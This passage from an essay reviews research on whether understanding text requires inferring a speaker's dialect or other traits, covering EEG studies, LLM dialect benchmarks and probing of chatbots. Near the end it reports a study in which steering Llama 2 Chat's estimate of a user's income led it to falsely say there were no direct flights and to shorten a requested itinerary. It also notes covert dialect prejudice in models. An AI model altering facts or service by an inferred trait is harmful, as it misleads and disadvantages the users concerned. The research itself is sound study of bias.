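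It is also difficult to write two messages that differ only in dialect. A tester who translated the first message as "My landlord is turning the heat off at night" might fail to convey that this happens regularly, which could matter legally. Even a good translation can change what a reader should conclude. African American English suggests that the tenant lives in the United States, so a system might reasonably cite American law in one answer and ask the other tenant which country they live in. The tester could prevent this by adding "in Chicago" to both messages, but would have to anticipate the problem.

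If a difference remains, the system may be prejudiced against the dialect, or it may have misunderstood "be turning" and answered a different question. Asking it to paraphrase both messages would help distinguish these causes. If the paraphrases match but the advice differs, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. If the paraphrase of the dialect version is wrong, a rule against using the author's dialect won't fix the answer, and the system may need to pay more attention to dialect.

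## Whether people use speaker traits to understand what is said

A chatbot that misreads "be turning" makes a mistake that a person familiar with the dialect would probably avoid. That person might recognise the construction, or might first infer the speaker's traits and use them to interpret the words. Psychologists have studied how much people rely on such inferences for more than 20 years, mostly by playing them recordings in which the voice doesn't fit the words. The inseparability position would lose its best example if people understood speech just as well without these inferences. Even if people do rely on them, a machine might still understand language without them, but its designers would have to find another way to reach the same interpretations.

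### Unlikely speakers

Most of these experiments use electrodes on the scalp to record voltages while people listen, and average the recordings over many sentences. The N400 is a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, and it is larger when the word is unexpected or hard to fit with what came before. The P600 is a positive shift that starts around 600 milliseconds after the word begins, and researchers usually associate it with repairing or rethinking a sentence, for example after a grammatical mistake.

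The timing matters because of an old theory that listeners first work out what a sentence means from its words and grammar, and only then consider who said it. If the theory is right, people can understand a sentence, at least in that first step, without considering the speaker.

Lattner and Friederici (2003), in *Talker's voice and gender stereotype in human auditory sentence processing*, played 32 German speakers 140 short sentences about the person talking, such as "I like to play soccer" and "I like to wear lipstick", each in both a man's and a woman's voice. Only the last word revealed whether the sentence fitted the stereotype of the speaker's sex. When it didn't, the listeners showed a P600 but no earlier response. Lattner and Friederici concluded that people retrieve the meaning of the words regardless of who is speaking, and take the speaker's sex into account later.

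Five years later, Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues, in *The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message*, reported a much earlier response. Their 160 test sentences could clash with the speaker's sex, age or social class. A man said "If only I looked like Britney Spears in her latest video", a young child mentioned drinking wine every evening, and someone with an upper-class accent mentioned having a large tattoo. The 24 Dutch listeners showed an N400 that began 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of the word that didn't fit the speaker. These words lasted about half a second on average, so the response usually began before the speaker had finished the word.

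The same listeners also heard nonsense such as "Dutch trains are sour and blue". This produced an N400 about four times as large, with the same pattern across the scalp. Van Berkum and colleagues inferred that a single early process combines the words with each other and with the speaker. The matching patterns make this plausible, although different sources in the brain can produce similar voltages at the scalp. The nonsense probably produced a larger N400 because it was stranger. Other listeners rated it 4.6 out of 5 for strangeness and rated the sentences from unlikely speakers only 3.5, since an upper-class person could have a tattoo.

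Van Berkum and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiment had given people time to get used to its speakers, each of whom said something atypical 17 or 18 times, compared with five times in the Dutch experiment. Wu and Cai (2026) offer another explanation in their review of the field, *Speaker effects in language comprehension*. They propose that listeners show an N400 when a statement is merely unlikely for the speaker, such as a man mentioning his regular manicure, and a P600 when it is so unlikely that they suspect an error, such as a man saying that he is pregnant. This fits the Dutch results fairly well, because only the statements that clashed with the speaker's sex produced a late positive shift as well, and a few of those were biologically impossible. It fits the German results badly, because listeners are unlikely to suspect an error when a woman says that she plays soccer.

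In some languages, grammar depends on a trait of the speaker. A Slovak woman says "išla" for "went" when talking about herself, and a man says "išiel". In *Electrophysiology of subject-verb agreement mediated by speakers’ gender*, Hanulíková and Carreiras (2015) found that verb endings that clashed with the speaker's voice produced an early negative response resembling an N400. Endings that clashed with a noun in the sentence, as when a masculine verb followed "the woman", produced a P600.

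The Slovak verb illustrates inseparability better than anything in the brain recordings. In a diary entry, the ending of "išla" ("went") marks the narrator as female, so a reader can't understand the ending without learning the narrator's gender. A reader who ignored the ending would still understand that somebody went.

### Accents and bonnets

People who find it odd that a child drinks wine have already understood the word "wine". Stronger evidence would show that a speaker's traits change which meaning of a word the listener retrieves. *Accent modulates access to word meaning* (Cai, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to providing it.

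One study tested words whose usual meaning differs between Britain and the United States. "Bonnet", for example, usually means part of a car in Britain and a hat in America. Participants heard single words in one of the two accents, typed the first thing that came to mind, and later indicated which meaning they had been thinking of. Across three experiments, British participants chose the American meaning 34% of the time when they heard American accents and 26% of the time when they heard British ones.

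American participants, who took part only in the first experiment, showed no reliable effect of accent. Nearly half said they heard British English less than once a month. Recognising a trait doesn't help listeners who don't know what it implies about the speaker's words.

A listener could respond to accents in this way without deciding where the speaker was from. Hearing "bonnet" in an American accent might simply bring back earlier times the listener heard it in that accent, when it usually meant a hat. To test this, Cai and colleagues blended British and American recordings of each word until listeners could not reliably say which accent they were hearing. They mixed these neutral words with others that had a clear accent, and told participants that the same woman had said them all. Participants who heard the neutral words among American ones chose more American meanings than participants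 who heard the identical recordings among British ones. The effect was about as large for the neutral words as for the accented ones.

The neutral words had no clear accent of their own, so the listeners must have carried something over from the rest of the list. At least for accents, then, people seem to keep a running estimate of the dialect rather than link each feature directly to a meaning, the other possibility raised earlier for a reader of many dialects.

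The American words might instead have made people think of America in general. This is plausible, because in an earlier study that Cai and colleagues describe, New Zealanders tended to hear a synthetic voice as more Australian when there were stuffed kangaroos and koalas in the room. To test this, Cai and colleagues ran a third experiment, in which half of the words appeared on a screen. The accents of the spoken words had no reliable effect on how people understood the written ones, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by 12 to 1. Participants apparently applied what they had learned about the speaker only to her speech. They had no reason to think that she had written the words on the screen, so the result doesn't show that readers ignore a writer's dialect.

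Accent also affected speed and accuracy. In a fourth experiment, 120 British participants heard a word such as "bonnet" and had to decide quickly whether a second word, such as "car" or "hat", was related to it. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when the relevant meaning was the usual one in the speaker's dialect. A fifth experiment found a similar advantage for whole sentences, such as one about a mechanic repainting a bonnet.

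These effects are real but modest. In the first experiment, American participants chose the American meaning 78% of the time and British participants 28%, so the listener's own dialect mattered far more than the speaker's. Even when they heard an American voice, British participants chose the British meaning about two-thirds of the time. The speaker's dialect ought to matter most when listeners hear a single word with no context, because they have no other clue to what the speaker means, so people seem to use this trait much less than they could.

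### One system or two

Wu and Cai arrange theories of these effects between two extremes. On the two-system view, the brain processes voices and language separately. Listeners use the voice to build a model of the speaker, including age, sex and region, and this model then influences how they interpret the words. Brain scans support this view, showing that areas on the left side respond more to speech sounds and grammar, and areas on the right respond more to whose voice it is. On the one-system view, the brain stores words together with the voices they were heard in, and uses the same memories to recognise words and voices. This would explain why people are better at recognising a word from earlier in an experiment when the same speaker repeats it.

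The one-system view doesn't require trait inference, though it resembles the inseparability position. A listener can match sounds to remembered sounds without concluding that the speaker is American or 60 years old. In one experiment that Wu and Cai describe, people heard words along with background noises such as a barking dog, and later tried to identify distorted versions of the same words. Changing the background noise hurt their performance about as much as changing the speaker did. Worse performance with a new speaker therefore doesn't show that understanding a word requires inferring the speaker's traits.

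The two-system view gives traits a larger role in comprehension, although it still treats the two kinds of processing as separate. The results from the blended recordings favour this view, because listeners' estimate of the speaker's dialect affected how they understood words that didn't have a clear accent.

Wu and Cai combine the two views in their integrative model. A sound first activates detailed memories, which feed one pathway for language and another for the speaker. The listener's beliefs about the speaker then make some sounds, words and meanings more likely than others, much as in the Bayesian accounts described earlier. What the speaker says also changes those beliefs, as when a child keeps mentioning whisky. The model accommodates nearly all the findings in the review, but this is only limited support for it because it allows influence in both directions and at several stages.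 It would be easier to test if Wu and Cai specified how much each influence should matter in a given task.

The review's distinction between two kinds of speaker effect is more useful here. Speaker-demographics effects come from what a listener expects of a group. For example, when a speaker switched from "couch" to "sofa" for the same object, listeners showed a larger N400 if the speaker was a child, presumably because they expect children to stick to one word. Speaker-idiosyncrasy effects come from experience with a particular person. When someone who has been calling an object by one name switches to another, listeners take longer to find the object than when a newcomer uses the new name.

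Familiar voices are also easier to understand. One study in the review found this advantage even when researchers had altered the voices so much that listeners no longer recognised them. This complicates the proposal to allow inferring broad traits but not identifying individuals, because knowledge of one person's speech can evidently help a listener who doesn't know whose speech it is. That help would remain under a ban on naming people, but might be lost under a ban on storing anything specific to an individual.

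### Getting used to a speaker

Wu and Cai propose that listeners start with expectations about a stranger's group and replace them as they get to know the person. Wu, Rao and Cai (2025), in *Probabilistic adaptation of language comprehension for individual speakers*, tried to observe this. Thirty Mandarin-speaking participants listened to synthetic voices making statements about themselves, such as a man planning a manicure or an adult complaining that someone had taken his toys. A quarter of a speaker's statements went against stereotypes of the speaker's age or sex in one condition, and half did in the other.

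Neither condition produced an N400 or a P600, but the researchers found differences in the strength of two brain rhythms. Atypical statements weakened both rhythms when the speaker made few of them and strengthened both when the speaker made many. In a second experiment, a different speaker made the additional atypical statements, and only the faster rhythm still depended on how common they were. Wu and colleagues suggest that the faster rhythm reflects expectations about speakers in general, and that the slower one reflects a changing impression of a particular speaker. They had not predicted which rhythms would change, so the result needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence.

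The N400 appeared only in the Dutch experiment, in which each speaker made five atypical statements, compared with 17 or 18 in the German experiment and 30 or 60 in the first one. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including language and the position of the odd word, but this is the pattern we would expect if people soon stop holding a speaker to a stereotype. If so, broad traits matter mainly for understanding strangers, and matter less with each sentence a stranger says.

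### Surprise and misunderstanding

None of these brain responses is a failure to understand. Van Berkum and colleagues point out that people can notice the conflict when a man says he thinks he is pregnant, which shows that they have understood what the words mean regardless of the speaker. The N400 is an even poorer guide to understanding when it varies with personality. Wu and Cai report that more empathetic people show larger responses to unlikely speakers, but it would be strange to conclude that less empathetic people don't understand what a child means by "wine".

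An N400 can also appear when there is no message to understand. In *An Electrophysiological Study on the Neural Responses of Speaker Discrimination* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people listened to pairs of identical Mandarin syllables and judged whether the same person had said both. The N400 was larger when the speakers were different, perhaps because the second voice violated an expectation set up by the first. A change of voice can't explain the Dutch results, where each sentence had one voice throughout, but the study shows that the N400 doesn't only reflect how people process meaning.

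*Neurophysiological correlates of automatic integration of voice and gender information* reports an N400-like response when the gender of a verb clashed with the speaker's voice, even though listeners were not attending to the speech. This is some evidence against another worry, that people notice the speaker only because the experiment draws attention to odd combinations.

Speaker effects don't appear in every study, either. In *Listener characteristics modulate the semantic processing of native vs. foreign-accented speech*, Holt, Kung and Demuth (2018) played 30 Australians sentences such as "The lady bites the suitcase" in Australian and Mandarin accents. The N400 to the nonsensical word had the same size, timing and location for both accents. Earlier studies had found differences, but in places where foreign accents were less common than in Sydney. Thirty people might be too few to reveal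 a small difference.

*In the Words of Others* (Sala, Vespignani and colleagues, 2025) separated knowledge of the speaker from the sound of the voice. Its 48 Italian participants read the beginning of a sentence and then heard its last word from one of two speakers, one with a foreign accent. On half the trials, they saw the speaker's face beforehand. Seeing the face increased the difference in N400 between predictable and unpredictable words, which suggests that people use what they know about a speaker to prepare for the sounds to come. However, participants had already met both speakers, so they could have relied on memories of two individuals instead of inferring anything from a trait.

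People often understand speakers whose traits they have got wrong. Someone who mistakes a woman with a deep voice for a man on the telephone will still write down the right time for the appointment. A wrong guess can also make speech harder to understand. Van Berkum and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Rubin in which American listeners found standard American English harder to understand when they saw a picture of an Asian speaker. The voice was clear, so those listeners would have understood more if they had inferred nothing from the face. This result counts against the view that less trait inference must mean less understanding.

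### Testing readers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from speech, in which a listener can often tell a speaker's age and sex before hearing an informative word, whereas a reader has only the text. Wu and Cai describe a few studies that used writing. In one, readers found "Some people have noses with two nostrils" more acceptable when they thought a non-native speaker had produced it. In another, briefly hearing someone's foreign accent changed readers' N400s to written sentences attributed to that person. In a third, when readers believed that a language model had written the text, mistakes in meaning produced a smaller N400 and mistakes in grammar produced a larger P600.

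The readers in these studies learned about the author from a label or a recording, so they didn't have to infer a trait from the writing. The researchers measured acceptability or brain responses, not whether readers understood what an author meant.

The test suggested earlier, swapping "color" for "colour", would be more decisive if the writers could confirm what they meant. Researchers could collect paragraphs by British and American writers containing words such as "bonnet" and "quite", and ask each writer which meaning they intended. One group of readers would see the original text, a second would see it without any regional spelling or vocabulary around the ambiguous word, and a third would see it with the other country's spelling. If the third group identified fewer intended meanings than the second, readers would be relying on the cues even when they were false.

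The researchers could adapt the method used with the blended recordings to test whether those readers had estimated where the writer was from. They would put the regional spellings in one paragraph and the ambiguous word in another, then tell half of the readers that the same person wrote both and the other half that two people did. If the spellings affected the interpretation only for readers who thought there was one writer, those readers would be keeping track of the writer and not just the words. The researchers could also ask everyone afterwards where they thought the writer came from, to see whether the people who guessed wrong had also misread more of the ambiguous words.

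## Whether errors on dialect text show that trait inference is needed

Experiments with accents suggest that people continually estimate a speaker's dialect and use that estimate to choose between meanings. If language models need such an estimate too, they should misread dialect text whenever they fail to form one. Models do answer fewer questions correctly in dialect than in standard English, but they learn mostly from standard English and may have seen too few examples of a dialect's words and constructions to know what they mean. A model could therefore identify a dialect and still misread it, just as a visitor to Glasgow can recognise the accent without knowing that a "close" is the shared stairwell of a block of flats.

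The two explanations suggest different remedies. Naming the dialect should help a model that can interpret it but has failed to identify it, whereas a model that has never learned the dialect needs examples, and the name won't help. In practice, improvement from examples is hard to attribute to either explanation, because examples also train a model to recognise the dialect.

### Questions in African American English

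For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite questions from seven existing tests of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. The resulting test, ReDial, has 1,216 pairs of questions, and both versions of each question have the same right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 83.2% right in standard English and 71.6% in African American English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0%, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. These models date from 2024, and the result for o1 suggests that today's stronger reasoning models would lose less than GPT-4o did, though they might still lose some accuracy.

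About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the 240 planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it got 66.2% of the same dialect questions right. That instruction contains no information about the author or the dialect, so GPT-4o must already have been capable of understanding the dialect well enough to answer many of the questions it had missed. The extra reasoning may have helped it work out the dialect, or just keep track of the plan.

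Unfamiliar text in general doesn't explain the whole drop either. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until they were at least as hard for three models to predict as the dialect versions, and the two larger models still did worse on the dialect. However, a typing error usually has one obvious correction, while a reader can mistake an unfamiliar construction for a familiar one with a different meaning. For example, GPT-4o interpreted "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name. Interpreting it correctly required knowledge of how speakers use "gon'" to give instructions, which the model could not have got from the author's race.

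The researchers also asked models to restate each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both versions. But even with this fairly strong hint that the dialect questions weren't in standard English, models scored lower on them than they did on the standard versions without the instruction.

### Single grammatical features

If models fail because they don't know particular constructions, their errors should cluster around those constructions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on thousands of multiple-choice questions. A program applied grammatical rules from six dialects to the questions, sometimes one rule at a time.

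Three dialect rules caused much of the loss in accuracy: using "it" in place of "there" ("It's a dog in the yard"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun ("She my teacher"), and using "y'all" for "you". On the questions where a rule applied, each accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost to the full dialect, and for 64–85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English. Estimating the dialect could help with "It's a dog in the yard", because a speaker of standard English might say this to identify a shape in the dark. It seems unlikely to help with "y'all", which has no competing standard meaning.

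The paper's largest figures, drops of up to about 20%, need some care because they cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English, so the score could only go down. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 2B lost 15.6% of its correct answers when the questions were in African American English. But its overall score barely changed, from 34.1% in standard English to 34.2% in the dialect, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. A model that is often guessing will change some answers after any edit. GPT-4o-mini, which guesses less, fell from 71.5% to 69.2% on the same test. However, guessing can't explain why some dialect rules did much more harm than others. Dropping "the", for example, rarely did any.

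Nine of the 20 rules that reliably lowered accuracy belong to more than one dialect, so a developer could fix the errors they cause without knowing which dialect an author speaks. *DADA* (2023) describes a fix of this kind, which combines nearly 200 adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model), each trained for a single linguistic feature. Combining them improved performance on five English dialects.

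### Dialects of Vietnamese

For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions rewrite 400 test items from standard Vietnamese into their own dialects. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 percentage points lower on the rewrites, and GPT-4o, the strongest, scored about one point lower. The researchers also measured how predictable each rewrite was to a small reference model, compared with the standard version.

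| Dialect group | Surprise relative to standard Vietnamese | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 (a gain) |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 |

The drops follow the surprise scores almost exactly, as the exposure explanation predicts. But there are only six dialects, and a model that has rarely seen a dialect will probably also be bad at identifying it. Reviewers also judged that only 72% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, so some may have changed the question.

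Scores fell most on average, by 5.2 points, when models had to find an answer in a passage. For this task, the researchers rewrote only the question and left the passage in standard Vietnamese. A reader who doesn't know that a regional word and a standard word mean the same thing will struggle to match them, whatever they conclude about who is asking.

A study of Japanese dialects supports the exposure explanation more directly. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate speech in 20 regional dialects into English. Adding dialect recordings to the training data narrowed the performance gap between dialect and standard Japanese. The gap could have narrowed because the models learned regional words or because they learned to recognise regions.

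### Naming the dialect

Changing the prompt gives a model information without giving it any new training. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic problems into African American English. All seven models they tested did worse on the converted versions. GPT-4 fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in the social sciences but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on the logic problems. The researchers then tried several prompts meant to narrow the gap on MMLU:

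| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 |
| Several of these combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 |

A prompt that pointed out the dialect raised GPT-4's accuracy on the dialect questions by three points. Asking it to act as an expert teacher, which provides no information about the author, raised it by four. GPT-3.5 also scored higher with the teacher prompt than with the dialect prompt. Any prompt that encouraged more careful answers might therefore have produced much of GPT-4's gain from the dialect prompt.

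The dialect prompt helped only with dialect questions and slightly lowered accuracy on standard ones, while the teacher prompt helped with both. We would expect this if some of the errors came from failing to apply knowledge of the dialect. The dialect prompt still left nearly two-thirds of the gap, and part of that gap may come from converting the questions into dialect. When Zhou and colleagues converted questions back into standard English, they measured 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals, so the conversion to dialect may have changed what some questions meant.

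### Misidentification as the first failure

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit claim that models fail because they misidentify dialects. In one example, a shopping assistant receives an order for red pants in a medium. If the customer is British, the order is for underwear, but an assistant that assumes the customer is American will send trousers. Oh and colleagues suggest that misidentifying a dialect leads to errors in later tasks, such as answering questions and reasoning.

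The researchers generated conversations in nine national varieties of English, with linguists checking the rules for each. They tested 17 models on two tasks: naming the variety, and choosing which of several replies suited the user's variety. The best models scored about 70% on both. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American almost as often.

These results show that models often misidentify varieties, but not that misidentification causes misunderstanding. Neither task tests whether the model understood the user. Scores on both rise with model size, so a correlation between them could reflect general ability. Mistaking a Canadian for an American will also rarely cause a misunderstanding, because the two varieties share most of their vocabulary.

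One of the paper's own experiments comes closer to testing causation, and its results suggest that misidentifying the variety isn't the main obstacle to choosing replies. Oh and colleagues trained models on one of these tasks and tested them on the other. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to choose replies made it 16 to 19.5 percentage points better at identifying the variety in short conversations. Training models to identify varieties made them worse at choosing replies, by 10.6 points on average, though it should have helped if misidentification were the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that the identification training taught models to look for a few giveaway words. Narrow training can also damage other skills, so the result doesn't rule out misidentification as the main obstacle.

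Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiaLLM* that a modern model can understand an Indian, an Australian and a northern English customer who each complain about a late parcel, yet will answer all three in standard American English. Such a model would do badly at choosing replies in the user's variety, even if it did everything the customers asked. A fitting reply also doesn't prove understanding. Mizumoto and colleagues point out that a model can respond to "I ate xxx today" with "Was it good?" without knowing what xxx is, which is why they tested translation instead.

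Painter and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on text from 18 varieties of English, and then on ordinary instructions. The tests, run before and after training, included telling British, American and generic English apart and a set of language tasks in African American English. Llama 3.1 8B's identification score rose from 38.9 to 59.3, but its score on the African American English tasks barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.8. A further round of training lowered Gemma 3 4B's identification score from 26.4 to 13.7, but its score on those tasks rose slightly, from 43.7 to 45.1. In Qwen3-8B, both scores rose by about nine points. Better identification didn't reliably bring better comprehension. The comparison is imprecise, because a model could be poor at telling British from American spelling and still recognise African American English.

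The same experiment also complicates the exposure explanation. After training on the 18 varieties alone, all three models did worse on the African American English tasks. The training text may have contained little or no African American English. Training the models to follow instructions then raised Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B above their starting scores, but Gemma 3 4B regained only a little of what it had lost. More dialect text helps only if it includes the dialect being tested and the model keeps its other skills.

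### Two older repairs

Two methods from 2023 rest on opposite assumptions about what a model needs. Both use RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers produced the dialect versions of the tests with programs, so the texts contain dialect grammar but little dialect vocabulary.

The first method removes the difference between dialects. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, took 1,000 standard sentences, generated a dialect version of each, and trained an adapter to minimise

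‖h(standard) − h(dialect)‖

where h is the model's representation of the whole sentence. They also trained a second network to tell the two kinds of representation apart, and trained the adapter to fool it. If this worked perfectly, the two versions of a sentence would have identical representations, and no probe could tell which one the author wrote. This is invariance, and good answers from such a model would show that it could do without the author's dialect from that point on. Success would therefore favour separability.

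TADA raised the average score on African American English from 74.7 to 77.5, compared with 83.5 for standard English. Scores rose by 3.9 points on Singaporean English and by less than half a point each on Indian and Nigerian English. More than three-quarters of the gain on African American English came from a single test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, which has little to do with what an author meant. The average gain on the other six tests was about 0.8 points.

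TADA also needs a separate adapter for each dialect. Choosing the adapter requires knowing the author's dialect, so the system uses the trait before removing it. This is not a problem for a service with users from one region, but a system that receives messages from everywhere would have to identify each dialect first.

The second method, HyperLoRA, uses an explicit description of each dialect. In *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023) described each dialect with a list of numbers from the eWAVE atlas showing how common each grammatical feature is in it. A second network uses the list to produce an adapter for that dialect, even one it has never seen. If a model handles dialect text better with the description than without it, after the same training, then information about the dialect helps in a way that exposure alone did not, which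 would favour inseparability.

Xiao and colleagues made almost exactly this comparison. They trained two systems on the same four dialects, one with descriptions and one without, then tested both on Singaporean English. The system with descriptions averaged 72.5 and the one without averaged 71.3. RoBERTa with no dialect training scored 72.1, so training on other dialects slightly lowered the score unless the model was also given a description of how the new one differed. But most of the 1.2-point advantage from descriptions again came from the test of grammatical acceptability, and the average advantage on the other six tests was 0.2 points.

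The two systems also had different designs, so the description may not account for all of the benefit. Giving the network the wrong dialect's description would have been a useful check. The descriptions list constructions without identifying who uses them, so even a large benefit would show only that a reader needs to know the author's grammar. On the test of matching questions, HyperLoRA did about as well as TADA trained on 250 examples of the target dialect, or as few as 25 for Singaporean English, so a fairly small amount of exposure could replace the description on that test.

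### Telling people who wrote a tweet

There is clearer evidence that information about the author changed human readers' judgements. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked three groups of people to rate the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw each tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Any difference between the groups in previous exposure to the dialect should have been due to chance.

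People who saw only the text of tweets in African American English said that a tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when people were also told the dialect and 30.1% when they were also told the race. The share who said that a tweet offended them personally fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race. It fell to 23.2% with the dialect, but that change was not statistically significant.

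The label may have helped some of these readers understand the tweets better by reminding them of how words are used in African American English. In that dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him", but a commercial toxicity detector gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Knowing the construction would have helped readers as much as the label did.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case for the view that understanding language can be separated from inferring author traits. A word like "queer" can be a friendly self-description from a member of the group and an insult from an outsider, even if both speak the same dialect. The reader may need to know whether the author belongs to the group to tell which is meant, unless the rest of the text makes the author's attitude clear.

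The ratings don't show how much understanding improved, because Sap and colleagues never asked the writers what they had meant. Raters may also have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. Attitudes do affect such ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Naming the group could make a prejudiced reader's judgement worse. This is also a risk with language models, which have shown covert dialect prejudice.

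The improvement Hovy found from adding age or gender to text classifiers raises a similar difficulty. Suppose older customers give higher ratings than younger ones. A classifier given a reviewer's age can then predict the rating of an ambiguous review more accurately without interpreting any word differently. Data showing that the restaurant under review was popular would improve its accuracy for the same reason.

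### Holding exposure fixed

The decisive test would give several models the same exposure to a dialect and vary only their access to the author's group. Researchers could train four copies of one model on the same texts in the same order. The first copy would get each text labelled with its author's true group, the second would get random group labels, and the third would get no labels. The fourth would also get no labels, and its training would penalise it whenever a probe could identify the group from its representations.

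The researchers would then ask what new passages mean, after the writers had confirmed the answers. Some passages would contain an expression that different groups use to mean different things, with no other clue to the intended meaning. Others would contain dialect constructions with only one meaning.

| Comparison on the ambiguous passages | If exposure is enough | If the reader needs the author's group |
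|---|---|---|
| True labels against random labels | Little difference | True labels do better |
| No labels against no labels with a penalty | Little difference | The penalised model does worse |

The second comparison matters because an unlabelled model might infer the group itself and do as well as the labelled one. The labels would then look useless even though the model was relying on the trait. The passages with only one meaning are a check on the penalty. If the fourth model did equally badly on those, the penalty would have impaired its handling of the dialect as well as its estimate of the group.

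Researchers could run a simpler version without training a model. They could give an existing model the same dialect questions with a sentence naming the true dialect, a sentence naming a false one, or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Zhou and colleagues' teacher prompt partly served as the irrelevant sentence, but they did not test a false dialect. Detecting a gain like the three points they found would take about 3,400 questions per prompt if each prompt were tested on different questions, and usually fewer if all were tested on the same ones.

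## Whether language models act on the traits found in their internal states

Researchers can test a model's understanding of dialect by changing the text or the prompt, or they can use probes to examine the model's internal representations. Probes often find a user's age, gender or income there, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on the trait, let alone that it would understand less without that information.

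The illustrative figures for "quite good", where using spelling raised a reader's accuracy from 55% to 81.5%, show how a model could use an estimate of a writer's origin without needing it. Suppose a language model also scores 81.5%, and a probe finds such an estimate in its representations. Researchers could swap the estimates, so that the model processes every review with British spelling as American and vice versa. If the model relied entirely on the estimate, it would now choose the less likely meaning every time, and the drop in its score to 18.5% would show that it uses the estimate.

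To find out whether the model needs the estimate, the researchers would have to remove it without substituting a false one, which could mislead even a model that does well without an estimate. If the score then fell to 55%, that would mean the model had no other way to benefit from the spelling. If it stayed at 81.5%, the model must have another way to work out the meaning, such as a direct link between "colour" and the lukewarm sense of "quite".

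A model can also use an inferred trait without any effect on comprehension. If a chatbot recommends cheaper hotels to a user it has classed as poor, the inference changes its advice but not its understanding of the request.

### Steering a chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal states of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They generated 13,900 labeled conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play users with assigned traits. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained "reading probes" to predict the trait from the model's state at the end of that sentence. They also trained "control probes"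 on the state at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%.

Each probe also provides a direction in which to push the model's state, for example towards "older adult". If h is the state, v the direction and N the strength of the push, the new state is

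h′ = h + Nv

Chen and colleagues applied this to ten of the model's layers while it answered 30 questions per trait. They chose questions whose answers might depend on the trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question once for each of two contrasting groups, and GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups. It matched them correctly for 28 to 30 of the 30 questions when the push came from the control probes, and for 24 to 28 when it came from the reading probes. The control probes were therefore better at changing the answers even though they read traits slightly less accurately, so the best place to read a trait is evidently not always the best place to change its effect.

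Some effects went beyond taste. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status was pushed towards low, it said there were no direct flights. Another user asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the status to low, and got eight days. These answers are better evidence of harmful use than the hairstyles, because a user's income has no bearing on which flights exist or how many days the user asked for. The eight-day plan also shows that altering the estimate can interfere with comprehension, but not that the original estimate was helping the model understand.

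The Maldives request came from a study in which 19 people used a dashboard that displayed the model's apparent inferences about them. After six turns of conversation, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Always answering "adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

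### What the wording gives away

A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs can predict the property without a language model. The ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom. Only a score above the floor is evidence that the model has worked out something the simple inputs don't already provide.

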